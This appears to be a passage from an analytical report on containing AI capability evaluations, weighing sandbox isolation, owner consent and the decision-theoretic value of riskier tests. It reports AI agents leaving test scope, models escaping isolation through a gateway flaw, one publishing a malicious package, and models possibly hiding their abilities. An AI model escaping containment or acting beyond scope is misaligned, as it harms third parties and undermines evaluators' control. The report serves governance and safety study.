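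Making tasks solvable reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. AISI's agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Requiring solvable tasks can also restrict the evaluation, because evaluators sometimes want tasks at the very limit of a model's ability, where an agent can fail for hours even though the task isn't faulty. A reference solution would show that a route exists for those tasks, but the agent would still be under much the same pressure to find another one.

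### Degrees between sealed and open

The debate is easier to settle for a particular test than in general, because a sandbox has more than one setting. AISI's sandboxing protocol, which accompanies the software in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, classifies isolation on three separate scales:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code at all.
- Host isolation keeps the model from breaking out onto the machine that runs the sandbox.
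- Network isolation controls what the model can reach on other systems, including the internet.

The technical lead and the senior person responsible for the risk discuss each evaluation and choose a level on each scale. The toolkit offers ordinary containers for simple tests, a system for managing many containers for more complex tests, and full virtual machines for high-risk work. The program that runs the evaluation stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it.

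A test can therefore be strict on one scale and lax on another. In July 2026, AISI's agents never broke out of their virtual machines, but they did not need to because the network was open. AISI had built the toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran code safely but blocked the internet. Its main worry at the time was that an agent would accidentally damage infrastructure, and a sandbox designed around that worry protects the evaluator better than it protects third parties.

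METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, offers finer control over the network in its evaluation software, Hawk. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two levels. At "strict", the sandbox runs with few privileges behind an extra barrier and can reach only what the evaluators have listed. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's files specify what it can reach. Both levels start with no internet access, which METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* calls the "required posture" for cyber evaluations unless the terms of a particular test explicitly include the internet.

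Between no connection and a completely open one, the strict level allows several arrangements.

| Network setting | What the agent can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | Reach the other machines in the same simulated test | The agent may find a flaw in the sandbox |
| Named sites, mostly read-only | Download files and copy code from the listed sites | Data can leak out inside the address of a requested page |
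| Named sites with added permissions | Also send the kinds of request that evaluators have listed for particular pages | The agent may misuse whatever they have permitted |
| Whole internet through a proxy | Open connections to any public site, with a log of where each went and how much data it carried | The log shows an attack but does not prevent it |
| Whole internet without a proxy | Connect to any public site | Hawk keeps no log of requests and sets no limit on their type |

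The read-only setting would have let AISI's agents download many of the tools they needed. Under Hawk's rules, an agent can copy code from GitHub but cannot upload any, so it presumably could not have proposed a malicious change to a real project. It also could not have reached an anonymity network unless somebody had added that network to the allowlist.

The strict level also handles mistakes well. If a task requests internet access that the evaluators have not allowed, Hawk does not start it. A forgotten setting therefore causes a failed run, whereas Irregular's forgotten setting left a connection open. This may be the best practical argument for sealing by default, since it holds even for evaluators who expect to grant exceptions often. But Hawk uses the standard level by default, and at that level a single line in a task's file opens access to the whole internet. An evaluator who reuses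 someone else's task could therefore allow internet access without realizing it.

Partial access also has weaknesses. Some AI companies offer web search that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules do not apply, so METR advises evaluators to treat enabling it as granting network access. One of the networks available in Hawk lets an agent upload files to a listed software index. This gap is serious because, in one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package index, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

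The gateway may also fail. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the server they used to fetch software packages. Every added connection gives an agent another program to attack, and evaluators suspect these agents of being good at such attacks. METR therefore advises pairing isolation, which it says "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", with live human approval on high-risk runs.

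### What came of the August debate

Several organizations promised common rules in August 2026, and their progress since then has been uneven.

Irregular said it would publish a white paper on secure evaluations, including standards for internet access. By early November it was still preparing the paper and had not announced a date. The news site The Record had already quoted a critic who complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the company's account of its incidents. If a firm wants outsiders to trust its controlled connections, it will need to publish details they can check.

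OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, covering how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation and conditions for stopping. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies, and to contribute to Irregular's white paper. For its most capable unreleased models, it set a goal of alerting safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

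AISI changed its default and now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation. It said it would also add the fine-grained network controls from its other evaluations to its cyber ranges to preserve realism. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

In July, shortly before the disclosures, an international network of AI institutes published a guide to help outside evaluators measure a model's abilities (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers how to choose an evaluation, design its protocol and draw out the model's full capability, which is the part of the problem that matters most to the realists.

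On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued ten voluntary practices that are the closest thing to a shared standard on containment. Their title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices mainly cover incident preparation and response, but they begin with access controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they call for operators to use strict lists of permitted network destinations, send that traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find misconfigurations often. They also call for operators to start a test only when leadership is satisfied with the risk, and to verify containment after an incident before restarting.

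These practices fall between the two views. The agencies would limit access to what the task needs but do not require a sealed sandbox, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That limit rules out AISI's former default of a fully open connection, but it does not specify how an evaluator shows that a task needs a connection. The agencies also advise against using AI systems to attack the controls if out-of-scope actions could harm critical systems, which supports Anthropic's insistence on running its escape tests offline.

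A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices address the organizations running the tests, although about half of the known incidents reached somebody else. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The practices do ask operators to notify affected third parties, but notification helps them only after an agent has reached them.

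NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide and create a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The White House, however, does not plan to publish the details of its framework for assessing the cyber risks of leading models, Semafor reported in August in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR noted that those evaluators still have no uniform set of rules.

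### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree less than the August headlines suggested. Both switch off filters to measure ability, and both accept that someone has to watch the test. Lahav asks for controlled access for certain models, not an open range, and Anthropic allows exceptions to its sealed one. AISI, which had the most open practice of the three, now also checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, as Anthropic does.

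Irregular and Anthropic differ over what an evaluator has to show before opening a connection. Irregular argues that some results are not worth having without internet access. Anthropic makes an exception only if people can detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The least-intrusive-test principle requires both a more informative result and this kind of control, because a well-monitored connection that adds nothing to the result is an unnecessary risk, however small, and an informative one is still a bad idea if nobody could stop the agent in time.

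If a model succeeds on a sealed range, it has the ability, and there is no need to open the range to prove it. The two sides would also read a failure differently. Evaluators who prefer realistic conditions will suspect that the model lacked something a real attacker would have. Those who prefer sealed tests can search the run's log for whatever the model tried to fetch, copy that into the range and rerun the test. This should work when the missing item is a program or a manual.

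It works less well when the attack depends on researching or deceiving people. Evaluators can fill a range with simulated employees, but these may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, and evaluators could not tell which from a score on the range. Volunteers who agreed to be targets would be a better check, but recruiting them would take longer than the two or three days Irregular usually gets.

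## The consent view: no benefit justifies testing what the owner has not authorized

Irregular and Anthropic both treat contact with outsiders as a risk that evaluators have to control. On the consent view, evaluators have no right to take that risk on someone else's behalf, however well they control it. They may not run the test without permission from the target's owner.

The consent view treats authorization as a limit on which tests may be run, whereas a weighing approach treats it as one consideration among several. Suppose testers estimate that probing a hospital's network would prevent $10 million of losses across the health service and expose the hospital to $10,000 of expected damage. Someone who weighs everything might count the missing permission as a further cost of, say, $100,000 and still go ahead. On the consent view, the testers must ask the hospital and not run the test if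 it refuses. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of limit a side constraint, because it restricts how people may pursue a goal, however valuable the goal is. Permission is necessary on this view but not sufficient, since the least-intrusive-test principle would still rule out a needlessly disruptive test that the hospital had agreed to.

One reason for this strictness is that testers are poorly placed to weigh a test's benefits against its risks. They want the result, they don't bear the consequences of their own mistakes, and they lack facts that the owner has. In Duggan's account, for example, no outsider could have guessed that a ping sweep would make the robotic arm swing.

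The other, practical reason is that testing without permission removes many of the safeguards that would have made the test less dangerous. An owner who knows about a test can point out fragile machines, keep staff on call and tell the testers to stop, but one who doesn't know has to treat the test as an attack.

The law is often similar. Guinchard explains in *Towards a supportive legal environment for global cybersecurity* that a 2013 EU directive on computer attacks defines access "without right" by reference to the owner's authorization. The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also relies on consent. On Guinchard's reading, the Act gives no defence to a tester who reasonably but wrongly believed that the owner had consented.

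### What an owner agrees to

NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, SP 800-115, includes a template for rules of engagement. Many tests also have an assessment plan, which covers much of the same ground. The rules of engagement go further by authorizing acts that the client's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. The two documents cover:

- the systems to test, listed by address, and an "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone, such as a critical payroll database;
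- the methods that testers may and may not use, in some detail (if they will crack passwords, the plan should explain how they will get them);
- the hours of the test and the addresses of the testers' machines, so that administrators can distinguish the test from a real attack;
- the conditions for halting, and a process for letting the testers resume;
- how testers will store, send and destroy the data they collect;
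- signatures from at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management.

A client can authorize testing only of what it controls, and it may be mistaken about which systems those are. NIST therefore advises testers to check that every public address on the client's list belongs to the client. If some of the client's systems are on another company's network, that company "usually must also consent in writing". NIST describes a similar case, in which several organizations share a server.

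GitLab, a software company, applies this to its own staff and suppliers in its *Red Team Rules of Engagement*. Its internal red team may attack any system the company manages, without asking each time, as long as it follows the rules. Outside systems that GitLab uses for business are also in scope, but these "often require permission from the system owners", which the team obtains when necessary. NIST's "usually" and GitLab's "often" both allow for exceptions, possibly because some cloud providers give customers standing permission to test their own accounts.

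GitLab requires more than the owner's consent for tests of employees' laptops. The company owns the laptops, but its red team may attack one only if the employee who uses it has opted in. Even then, the team does not touch the webcam, the microphone or the employee's home network. If the employee changes their mind after an attack, the team deletes any data it took from the laptop.

GitLab's practice also shows that authorized tests can still surprise people. In what it calls stealth operations, most responders don't know that the attack is a test, but leaders of the incident-response team, a senior manager and a small group of "trusted participants" have approved it beforehand. If a security director asks in a designated channel whether some activity belongs to the red team, the red team pauses until there is a definite answer. It also pauses any activity that it thinks may be affecting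 live systems.

### Excusing research that was restrained

Many people who look for security flaws do so without a contract. Some companies publish disclosure policies that invite them to look. *Rethinking Cybersecurity Research Governance* (Rampášek and Mesarčík, 2025) reports that many of these policies, but not all, expressly permit researchers to probe a system if they follow certain rules.

Guinchard finds that such policies settle less than they appear to. They typically ban crude attacks, such as flooding a site with traffic, which serious researchers would not attempt. For everything else, they tend to impose a general duty to act proportionately. A researcher and the company that wrote the policy can easily disagree about what that means. Guinchard concludes that arguments about authorization are really about whether the search was necessary and proportionate, and wants the law to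 address that question directly through a public-interest defence. Otherwise, a private company could in effect decide what counts as a crime by changing its policy.

Dutch prosecutors have used a test of this kind since 2013. They ask whether the research served a general interest in a democratic society, whether the researcher's actions were proportionate to the goal, and whether a less intrusive course was available. The last question, which the Dutch call subsidiarity, is the same as the necessity step of proportionality. Prosecutors also consider whether the researcher followed the national procedure for coordinated disclosure, under which researchers report a flaw to the owner and allow time for a repair before the public learns of it.

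In *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, Fiorinelli and Zucca (2024) describe a hacker who broke into a hospital's computers and claimed ethical motives, but admitted returning to the server more than once out of curiosity. He had also opened the patient records of particular celebrities. His first entry had already proved that an outsider could get in. A brief second visit might have shown whether the hospital had fixed the problem, but reading a celebrity's medical history revealed nothing about the flaw and invaded the patient's privacy.

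Several countries now protect researchers who stop early enough, though they do so in different ways.

| | Legal protection | How far the researcher may go | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2013 | Prosecutors use their discretion | No further than is proportionate, by the least intrusive course | The researcher follows the disclosure procedure |
| Lithuania, 2021 | The research is legal, whatever the motive | Must stop once the flaw is found, leave data and systems intact, and not try to break passwords | Report within 24 hours to the owner or the national authority, and keep the flaw confidential |
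| United States, 2022 | Federal prosecutors should decline the case | Must carry out the research in a way designed to avoid harm | Use them mainly to make the technology or its users safer |
| Belgium, 2023 | No offence, if the researcher had no intent to defraud or harm | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | Tell the owner no later than the national response team, and publish only with that team's agreement |

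Belgium departs furthest from the consent view, because its 2023 law protected researchers whether or not the target had agreed. Lithuania's rule is the easiest to apply during a test, because a researcher can tell whether they have found the flaw but may not know whether a judge will later consider the next step proportionate. Italy had no specific rule when Fiorinelli and Zucca wrote. They found a single Italian decision on ethical hacking, from 2019, in which the court accepted a researcher's conduct because he had reported the flaw immediately and repeatedly. The court gave no clear legal basis, so other researchers could not rely on the decision.

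The US protection comes from a charging policy that the Justice Department issued in May 2022, and it covers only criminal cases. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that anyone who suffers damage or loss from unauthorized access can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher whom prosecutors decline to charge under the policy could therefore still have to pay compensation.

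Defenders of consent can fairly object that, under all these schemes, prosecutors and courts judge a researcher's restraint only after the patient's records have been read. The rules may deter some researchers from going too far, but they give the patient no chance to refuse.

### Where this leaves people who test AI

The law is less settled for researchers who use AI agents to test other people's systems for flaws. NextJenSecurity writes that the law has yet to catch up with AI, and advises researchers to follow the same principles whatever tools they use. It also warns that automation can conflict with the duty to minimize harm, particularly if the tool is largely untested. An agent that finds an open database may copy half of it before anyone looks, whereas a person could decide to stop after finding it.

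The Justice Department's policy may not cover every test of an AI model. It covers people who access a computer to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". That description seems to fit a researcher who shows that a chatbot reveals one customer's data to another. It is less clear whether it fits a researcher who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, since nobody has bypassed a password or read a file they shouldn't have.

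Permission from the company avoids much of this uncertainty. Anthropic, for example, runs an invitation-only program that rewards people for finding universal jailbreaks, which get around Claude's safety protections in general. But a company that chooses its testers can leave out those it expects to be critical.

Rampášek and Mesarčík find no coherent legal framework for security researchers in the EU, whether or not they work on AI. The rules that implement NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, require digital-infrastructure companies to have procedures for handling reports of flaws, but give no legal protection to the people who send them. The Cyber Resilience Act urges member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability, but only in a recital, which explains the law without creating a duty.

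### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether someone could slip a security flaw into Linux by disguising it as a repair. Linux is the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and its maintainers review proposed changes. Using false names, the researchers emailed them a handful of small patches. The flawed ones appeared to fix a minor bug but would have helped create a more serious one. Wu and Lu said they had warned maintainers before any flawed patch could enter the code.

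The dispute became public in April 2021, when another member of the group sent patches that a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, took for more bad patches. He banned contributions from the university. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. They explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for bad patches.

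GitLab's stealth operations suggest a way around part of this difficulty. The Linux project's leaders could have approved the test and kept it secret from the reviewers. However, Linux maintainers don't all work for one company, so no manager can consent for all of them. Maintainers could instead have opted in to a test at some unannounced time in the following year, much as GitLab's employees do with their laptops. Those who agreed might be more careful than the rest, which would make the result somewhat less representative.

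How much the researchers knew before they sent anything also matters. Their paper examined more than a hundred earlier patches that had introduced bugs without the researchers' involvement, so the project's public history already showed that reviewers miss flaws. The live test could add evidence that reviewers also miss flaws planted on purpose, but a handful of patches is weak evidence of how often they do. If reviewers normally approved only 37% of such patches, they would still approve three out of three by chance about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

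The gain was modest, and the maintainers lost time and had to wonder whom they could trust. After the ban, volunteers rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions and found that the great majority were sound. Someone who holds the consent view would object to the first email. The Dutch questions take more analysis but lead to much the same verdict, because the researchers could have learned most of what they wanted to know in less intrusive ways.

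### Cathedral inside Anthropic's business systems

The Cathedral dispute is harder because Anthropic had invited people to attack it. Cathedral is a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to break in and failed, then deployed AI agents that found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

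The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. The intruders did not reach Anthropic's source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

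Anthropic says Cathedral broke the program's rules by not disclosing the full extent of what it did inside the systems. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice. Both could be true, since a tester can open very few files and still leave steps out of the report.

Cathedral's route raises the question of whether a client can authorize tests of its suppliers' systems, which the two companies' public argument largely leaves aside. Fiorinelli and Zucca note that bug bounty programs typically exclude web applications hosted by third parties because the organization does not control them. Anthropic could permit Cathedral to use Anthropic's own accounts with a supplier, but probably not to attack the supplier's servers. Cathedral did notify the software makers, and Anthropic disabled the affected services until their makers confirmed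 the repairs. These steps helped the suppliers afterwards but were not a substitute for asking their permission first.

Logging in to a system that should have kept the agent out was enough to prove the flaw. To show how serious it was, Cathedral could have listed the systems it could reach and opened one harmless record in each. Anthropic knows what its personnel system contains, so it would have learned little more from Cathedral reading salaries or messages. Actual documents are more persuasive to people outside the company, and Cathedral had its own interest in persuading them. Its report circulated among US government agencies, and three federal agencies had recently hired it for cybersecurity work. Inc. Russia reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious, but the seriousness of the flaw does not show that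 the agents needed to open everything they opened.

A complete log would settle much of this. GitLab's red team records its techniques, with times and source addresses, and shares the relevant entries with any employee whose account or laptop it has compromised. A similar record from Cathedral would show when the agents first got in, what they opened afterwards, and whether the report left anything out.

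Even if Cathedral did leave something out of its report, it is debatable whether the intrusion was unauthorized. Guinchard warns that companies can threaten to withdraw permission after researchers have acted. Permission can limit a test only if it is clear beforehand. An incomplete report seems to justify withholding the reward, but not reclassifying an earlier, permitted login as a break-in.

### When the owner refuses

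The most damaging objection to the consent view is that it lets the owners with the most to hide block testing. Guinchard describes software companies that release a product first and fix it later, leaving their customers to bear the consequences of its flaws. Such a company has a strong incentive to refuse testing, and the customers whose data is at risk have no say in the decision.

Guinchard also cites research which found that paying outsiders for the flaws they find is between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as employing a permanent security team. But this research studied reward programs, in which companies had asked for help. It strongly supports inviting more researchers, but provides little evidence about uninvited ones.

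Researchers can sometimes avoid the veto by becoming the owner. Anyone can buy a router and attack it at home, and a US copyright exemption for security research covers devices that researchers own and possess. Researchers can likewise test a downloadable AI model on their own machines. They cannot do this with a closed model or an online service, which runs only on the company's machines.

For those cases, defenders of consent can reply that a public authority should be able to authorize a test that the owner refuses. The EU's AI Office has this power over the most advanced general-purpose models. For ordinary software, some countries have a national response team with a published disclosure policy, and Guinchard writes that researchers and companies understand such a policy as permission even if the company has given none. By Guinchard's count, only four EU countries had a national policy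 in April 2022, nine had none, and the other fourteen were still working on one. NIS2 has since required all of them to adopt one. A national policy offers limited protection abroad, so a researcher who follows one in Europe may still face a lawsuit over a server in Texas.

This reply works, but it changes the view. The owner no longer makes the final decision, and the authority has to weigh the benefit of the test against its harm, which the consent view was supposed to avoid. Only the rule that testers may not authorize themselves remains. That rule is still useful because someone who does not need the result decides before the test whether it should happen. But approval takes time, and criminals can exploit a serious flaw while officials consider the request. Belgium's approach is faster because the legislature sets the conditions in advance and the researcher judges whether a test meets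 them, but this returns part of the decision to the person who wants to run the test.

A public authority also needs legal power over each party that a test might affect. An order that lets evaluators test a company's AI model does not permit them to enter a third party's server, even if the model's agent reaches that server without being instructed to.

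## How to compare what a test would reveal with the harm it might do

An authority that can approve a test against the owner's wishes has to weigh what the test would reveal against the harm it might do. Evaluators face the same problem when they choose between a gentle test and a riskier, more revealing one. In decision theory, a test is worth the loss it is expected to prevent by changing someone's decision, so its value can be measured on the same scale as its harm.

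### What a result is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, explained how to value an experiment before anyone runs it. The decision maker lists the possible results and works out, for each one, which action would then be best and how it would turn out. The average over all the results, weighted by their probabilities, is the expected outcome with the experiment. The decision maker compares it with the expected outcome of acting straight away. In terms of losses, the value V of a test is

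V = min over a of Σ P(s) L(a, s) − Σ P(r) [min over a of Σ P(s | r) L(a, s)]

Here s is the true state (for example, whether a model is dangerous), a is an action, r is a test result and L is the loss. The term before the minus sign is the expected loss from the best action without a test, and the term after it is the expected loss when the decision maker sees the test result before choosing an action.

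If the test does no harm and uses no resources, V is never negative. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the standard proof to a 1967 note by I. J. Good and finds an earlier version in Frank Ramsey's manuscripts from the 1920s. V is above zero only if the result might change the decision.

The proof assumes that testing does not change the world. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail by describing an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, the received view among Bayesians is that apparent exceptions to Good's result all involve a hidden drawback to learning, which the decision maker should identify and weigh. In a security evaluation, the drawbacks include the harm the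 test does. Evaluators should therefore choose the riskier of two tests only if its extra value exceeds its extra expected harm.

### A sealed test and a live one

Suppose a company is choosing safeguards for a new model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. With light safeguards, the company loses nothing if the model is safe and 100 units if it is dangerous, where a unit could be $100,000. Heavy safeguards prevent that damage, but the company always loses 10 units because they also block legitimate users. The numbers are invented. Without a test, light safeguards have an expected loss of 20 units, so the company chooses heavy ones and loses 10.

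The company could first run a sealed test, with no internet connection, that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It would use heavy safeguards after an alarm and light ones after a clear result. The probability of an alarm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%, and the company wrongly clears a dangerous model 4% of the time. The expected loss is 0.24 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 6.4, so the sealed test is worth 3.6.

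A live test, with an internet connection, catches 95% of dangerous models with the same rate of false alarms. The expected loss falls to 0.27 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.7, so the live test is worth 6.3, or 2.7 more than the sealed one. Even a perfect test would leave a loss of 2, because the company would still pay for heavy safeguards on the 20% of models that need them. No test for this decision can be worth more than 8, so evaluators can reject one that would do more harm than that before they design it.

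### When one test is more informative than another

The live test would be at least as useful as the sealed one for any other decision about the same danger. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if a decision maker can do at least as well with it whatever the available actions and their losses. When there are two possible states and each test has two possible results, the more informative test is the one that leaves the chance of danger at least as high after an alarm and at least as low after a clear result. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 70% with the live test and 67% with the sealed test. After a clear result, it is 1.4% with the live test and 5.3% with the sealed test.

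Someone who had only the live result could also imitate the sealed test by adding noise. Randomly keeping 84% of the alarms and turning 1.8% of the clear results into alarms would reproduce the sealed test's error rates exactly. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that being able to imitate one test by adding noise to another's result is equivalent to the definition in terms of decisions.

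Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked this way. An assisted test, for example, gives the model hints that a real attacker would lack. It raises an alarm for 95% of dangerous models but also for 40% of safe ones. Its alarms are therefore less convincing than the sealed test's, but a result with no alarm is more reassuring. If heavy safeguards cost 10, the assisted test is slightly better, with a loss of 6.1. If they cost 50, the company would use light safeguards if it ran no test. An alarm from the assisted test would not change that decision, because it raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only 37%. The assisted test is therefore worthless at that cost, while the sealed test is still worth 4.

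*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with only two states, comparing tests comes down to comparing their rates of the two kinds of error. With more states, a small change in one rate can undo a ranking. For example, with three levels of danger, a good test might never raise an alarm at the lowest level, raise one half the time at the middle level, and always raise one at the highest. A nearly useless test with alarm rates of 40%, 50% and 60% ranks below it. If the middle figure rises to 51%, neither test ranks above the other, because adding noise to the good test's results can no longer reproduce the weaker test's alarm rates.

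Mougan and colleagues left open how to decide when two tests are equally informative. It helps to first name the decision that the test is meant to inform. A regulator that compares two tests for every possible use will often find that neither ranks above the other, but it can compare any two tests by their value for a particular decision.

### Adding the harm

Suppose the live test takes forty runs, and agents leave its scope as often as they did at AISI, in 10 of 122 runs. Agents would then leave scope in about 3.3 runs on average. If each of those runs does one unit of harm, the expected harm of 3.3 exceeds the live test's extra value of 2.7.

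| Plan | Expected loss from the choice of safeguards | Expected harm from testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sealed test | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Live test | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Live test with a monitor that prevents three quarters of the harm | 3.7 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Sealed test, then the live test if the result is clear | 3.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Sealed test, then the monitored live test if the result is clear | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

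The live test has a lower total than no test (7.0 against 10), but the sealed test's total is lower still. An evaluator who compared the live test only with no test would approve it and cause avoidable harm.

The live test becomes proportionate if a monitor prevents three quarters of the harm. It also becomes proportionate, though narrowly, if the company runs the sealed test first. The company then uses heavy safeguards after an alarm from either test and needs the live test only 76% of the time. It misses fewer dangerous models than with the live test alone but gets more false alarms. These two effects happen to cancel, so the loss stays at 3.7.

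The plans that use both tests assume that the two tests make errors independently. That may be optimistic, because a model that hides its ability in one test might also hide it in the other. Suppose the sealed test also misses every dangerous model that the live test misses, and only the false alarms remain independent. The loss then rises to 4.4. Without a monitor, the total is 6.9, and the company would do better to stop after the sealed test.

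The best plan in the table combines the monitor with the sealed test. The table omits the monitor's cost, but the company could spend up to about 1.9 units on it and still do better than with any unmonitored plan.

### When the decision is already made

If heavy safeguards carried a loss of only 0.5 instead of 10, the tests would not be worth running, even though they would be as accurate as before. After a clear result from the live test, the chance of danger is still 1.4%, so light safeguards have an expected loss of 1.4 and the company keeps the heavy ones. A clear result from the sealed test leaves an even higher chance of danger. Neither test alone could change the decision, so neither justifies any harm. Two clear results together would change it, but running both tests would save only about 0.1 on average, far less than the expected harm of the live runs.

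*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a 2025 guide to designing AI evaluations, therefore tells evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, adds that somebody has to be responsible for the decision. Otherwise testers can produce a compelling report that nobody has a duty to act on.

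The ability to act on a result matters as much as the willingness. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that monitors an AI agent already in use. They prove that evaluation has no value if the firm cannot make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. If the firm can repair only one of two faults, the value of learning which is worse is the difference in severity between them. A company that will not move its announced launch date is in a similar position to a firm with a fixed repair schedule, unless it can still change the safeguards.

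A result also loses value with age. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability shifted even between recorded updates. By their admittedly imprecise estimate, after about five weeks the uncertainty in a forecast from an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. When sampling error is small, their model puts the best interval between evaluations at √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ is the penalty for error in the estimate, and q is how fast the agent drifts. If c includes the expected harm, a test with four times the c should run half as often. Evaluators could use a sealed test for frequent checks and keep the live one for major changes.

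### Which result should trigger the riskier test

In the example, the company runs the live test if the sealed test finds nothing worrying. Regulators who follow Mougan and colleagues would often do the reverse, moving to a more demanding test when an early one gives a worrying result. Either can be right, depending on whether the first test tends to miss problems or raise false alarms.

The sealed test misses one dangerous model in five, so the live test could still change the decision after a clear result. After an alarm, the live test would not improve the decision, because the chance of danger is then two in three and even a clear live result would lower it only to 10%, where light and heavy safeguards have the same expected loss. The assisted test's clear results are reliable, but most of its alarms are false, so the live test is more useful for checking those alarms.

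| First test | Total if the company stops there | Total with a live test after a clear result | Total with a live test after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed: misses 20%, false alarms 10% | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Assisted: misses 5%, false alarms 40% | 6.1 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

These totals include the harm from unmonitored live runs. HonestCyberEval resembles the assisted test because it gives generous hints, while a closed range that lacks tools a real attacker would have is closer to the sealed test.

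Capability tests without such help probably err more often by missing danger. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says safety evaluations give only a lower bound on risk, because evaluators cannot always draw out everything a model can do. The AI Research Center's essay similarly says that a failed attack on a system's defences shows only that the testers' methods did not produce the behaviour, and that other methods may still do so.

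Improving the sealed test may be better than moving to the live one. *Best Practice*, the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests adjusting prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals and help the model understand the task. If that raised the sealed test's detection rate from 80% to 90%, its loss would fall to 4.6. The live test would then add only 0.9, barely more than the harm it does when a monitor is used.

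### "The numbers are guesses"

Evaluators can't know that a new model has, say, a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a sceptic may suspect them of choosing whichever figure permits the test they want. Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted that such figures are judgements but thought them unavoidable. An evaluator who refuses to state a probability still has to decide whether to run the test, and that decision implies one. The starting estimate may hardly matter once someone has collected plenty of data, but the choice of whether to collect any depends on it critically, at least when there is one chance to do so or each round is expensive.

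Evaluators can vary the guesses and see which conclusions still hold. In the example, the unmonitored live test is better than both the sealed test and no test only if the chance of danger is between about 24% and 42%. With the monitor, the range is about 6% to 60%, so two people who disagree about that chance could both approve the monitored version. However burdensome heavy safeguards are, the unmonitored live test adds at most about 2.8 units if the other numbers stay the same, which is less than its 3.3 units of harm.

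The amount of harm matters more. The live test breaks even with the sealed one at about 0.8 units of harm per out-of-scope run. AISI found no real-world harm from its ten runs, so an estimate of one unit per run may be too high, although AISI and the outsiders it contacted still had to investigate and clean up. The rate of out-of-scope runs also varied greatly between models. Evaluators should write down their estimates before the test. Preferably, someone who does not need the result should estimate the harm.

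### Rare disasters

A harder objection is that the worst outcomes can outweigh everything else in the sum. Suppose each out-of-scope run also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. That adds 10 units of expected harm per out-of-scope run, or about 33 for the whole test. Even if the monitor prevents three quarters of that harm, the rest exceeds the 8 units a perfect test would be worth.

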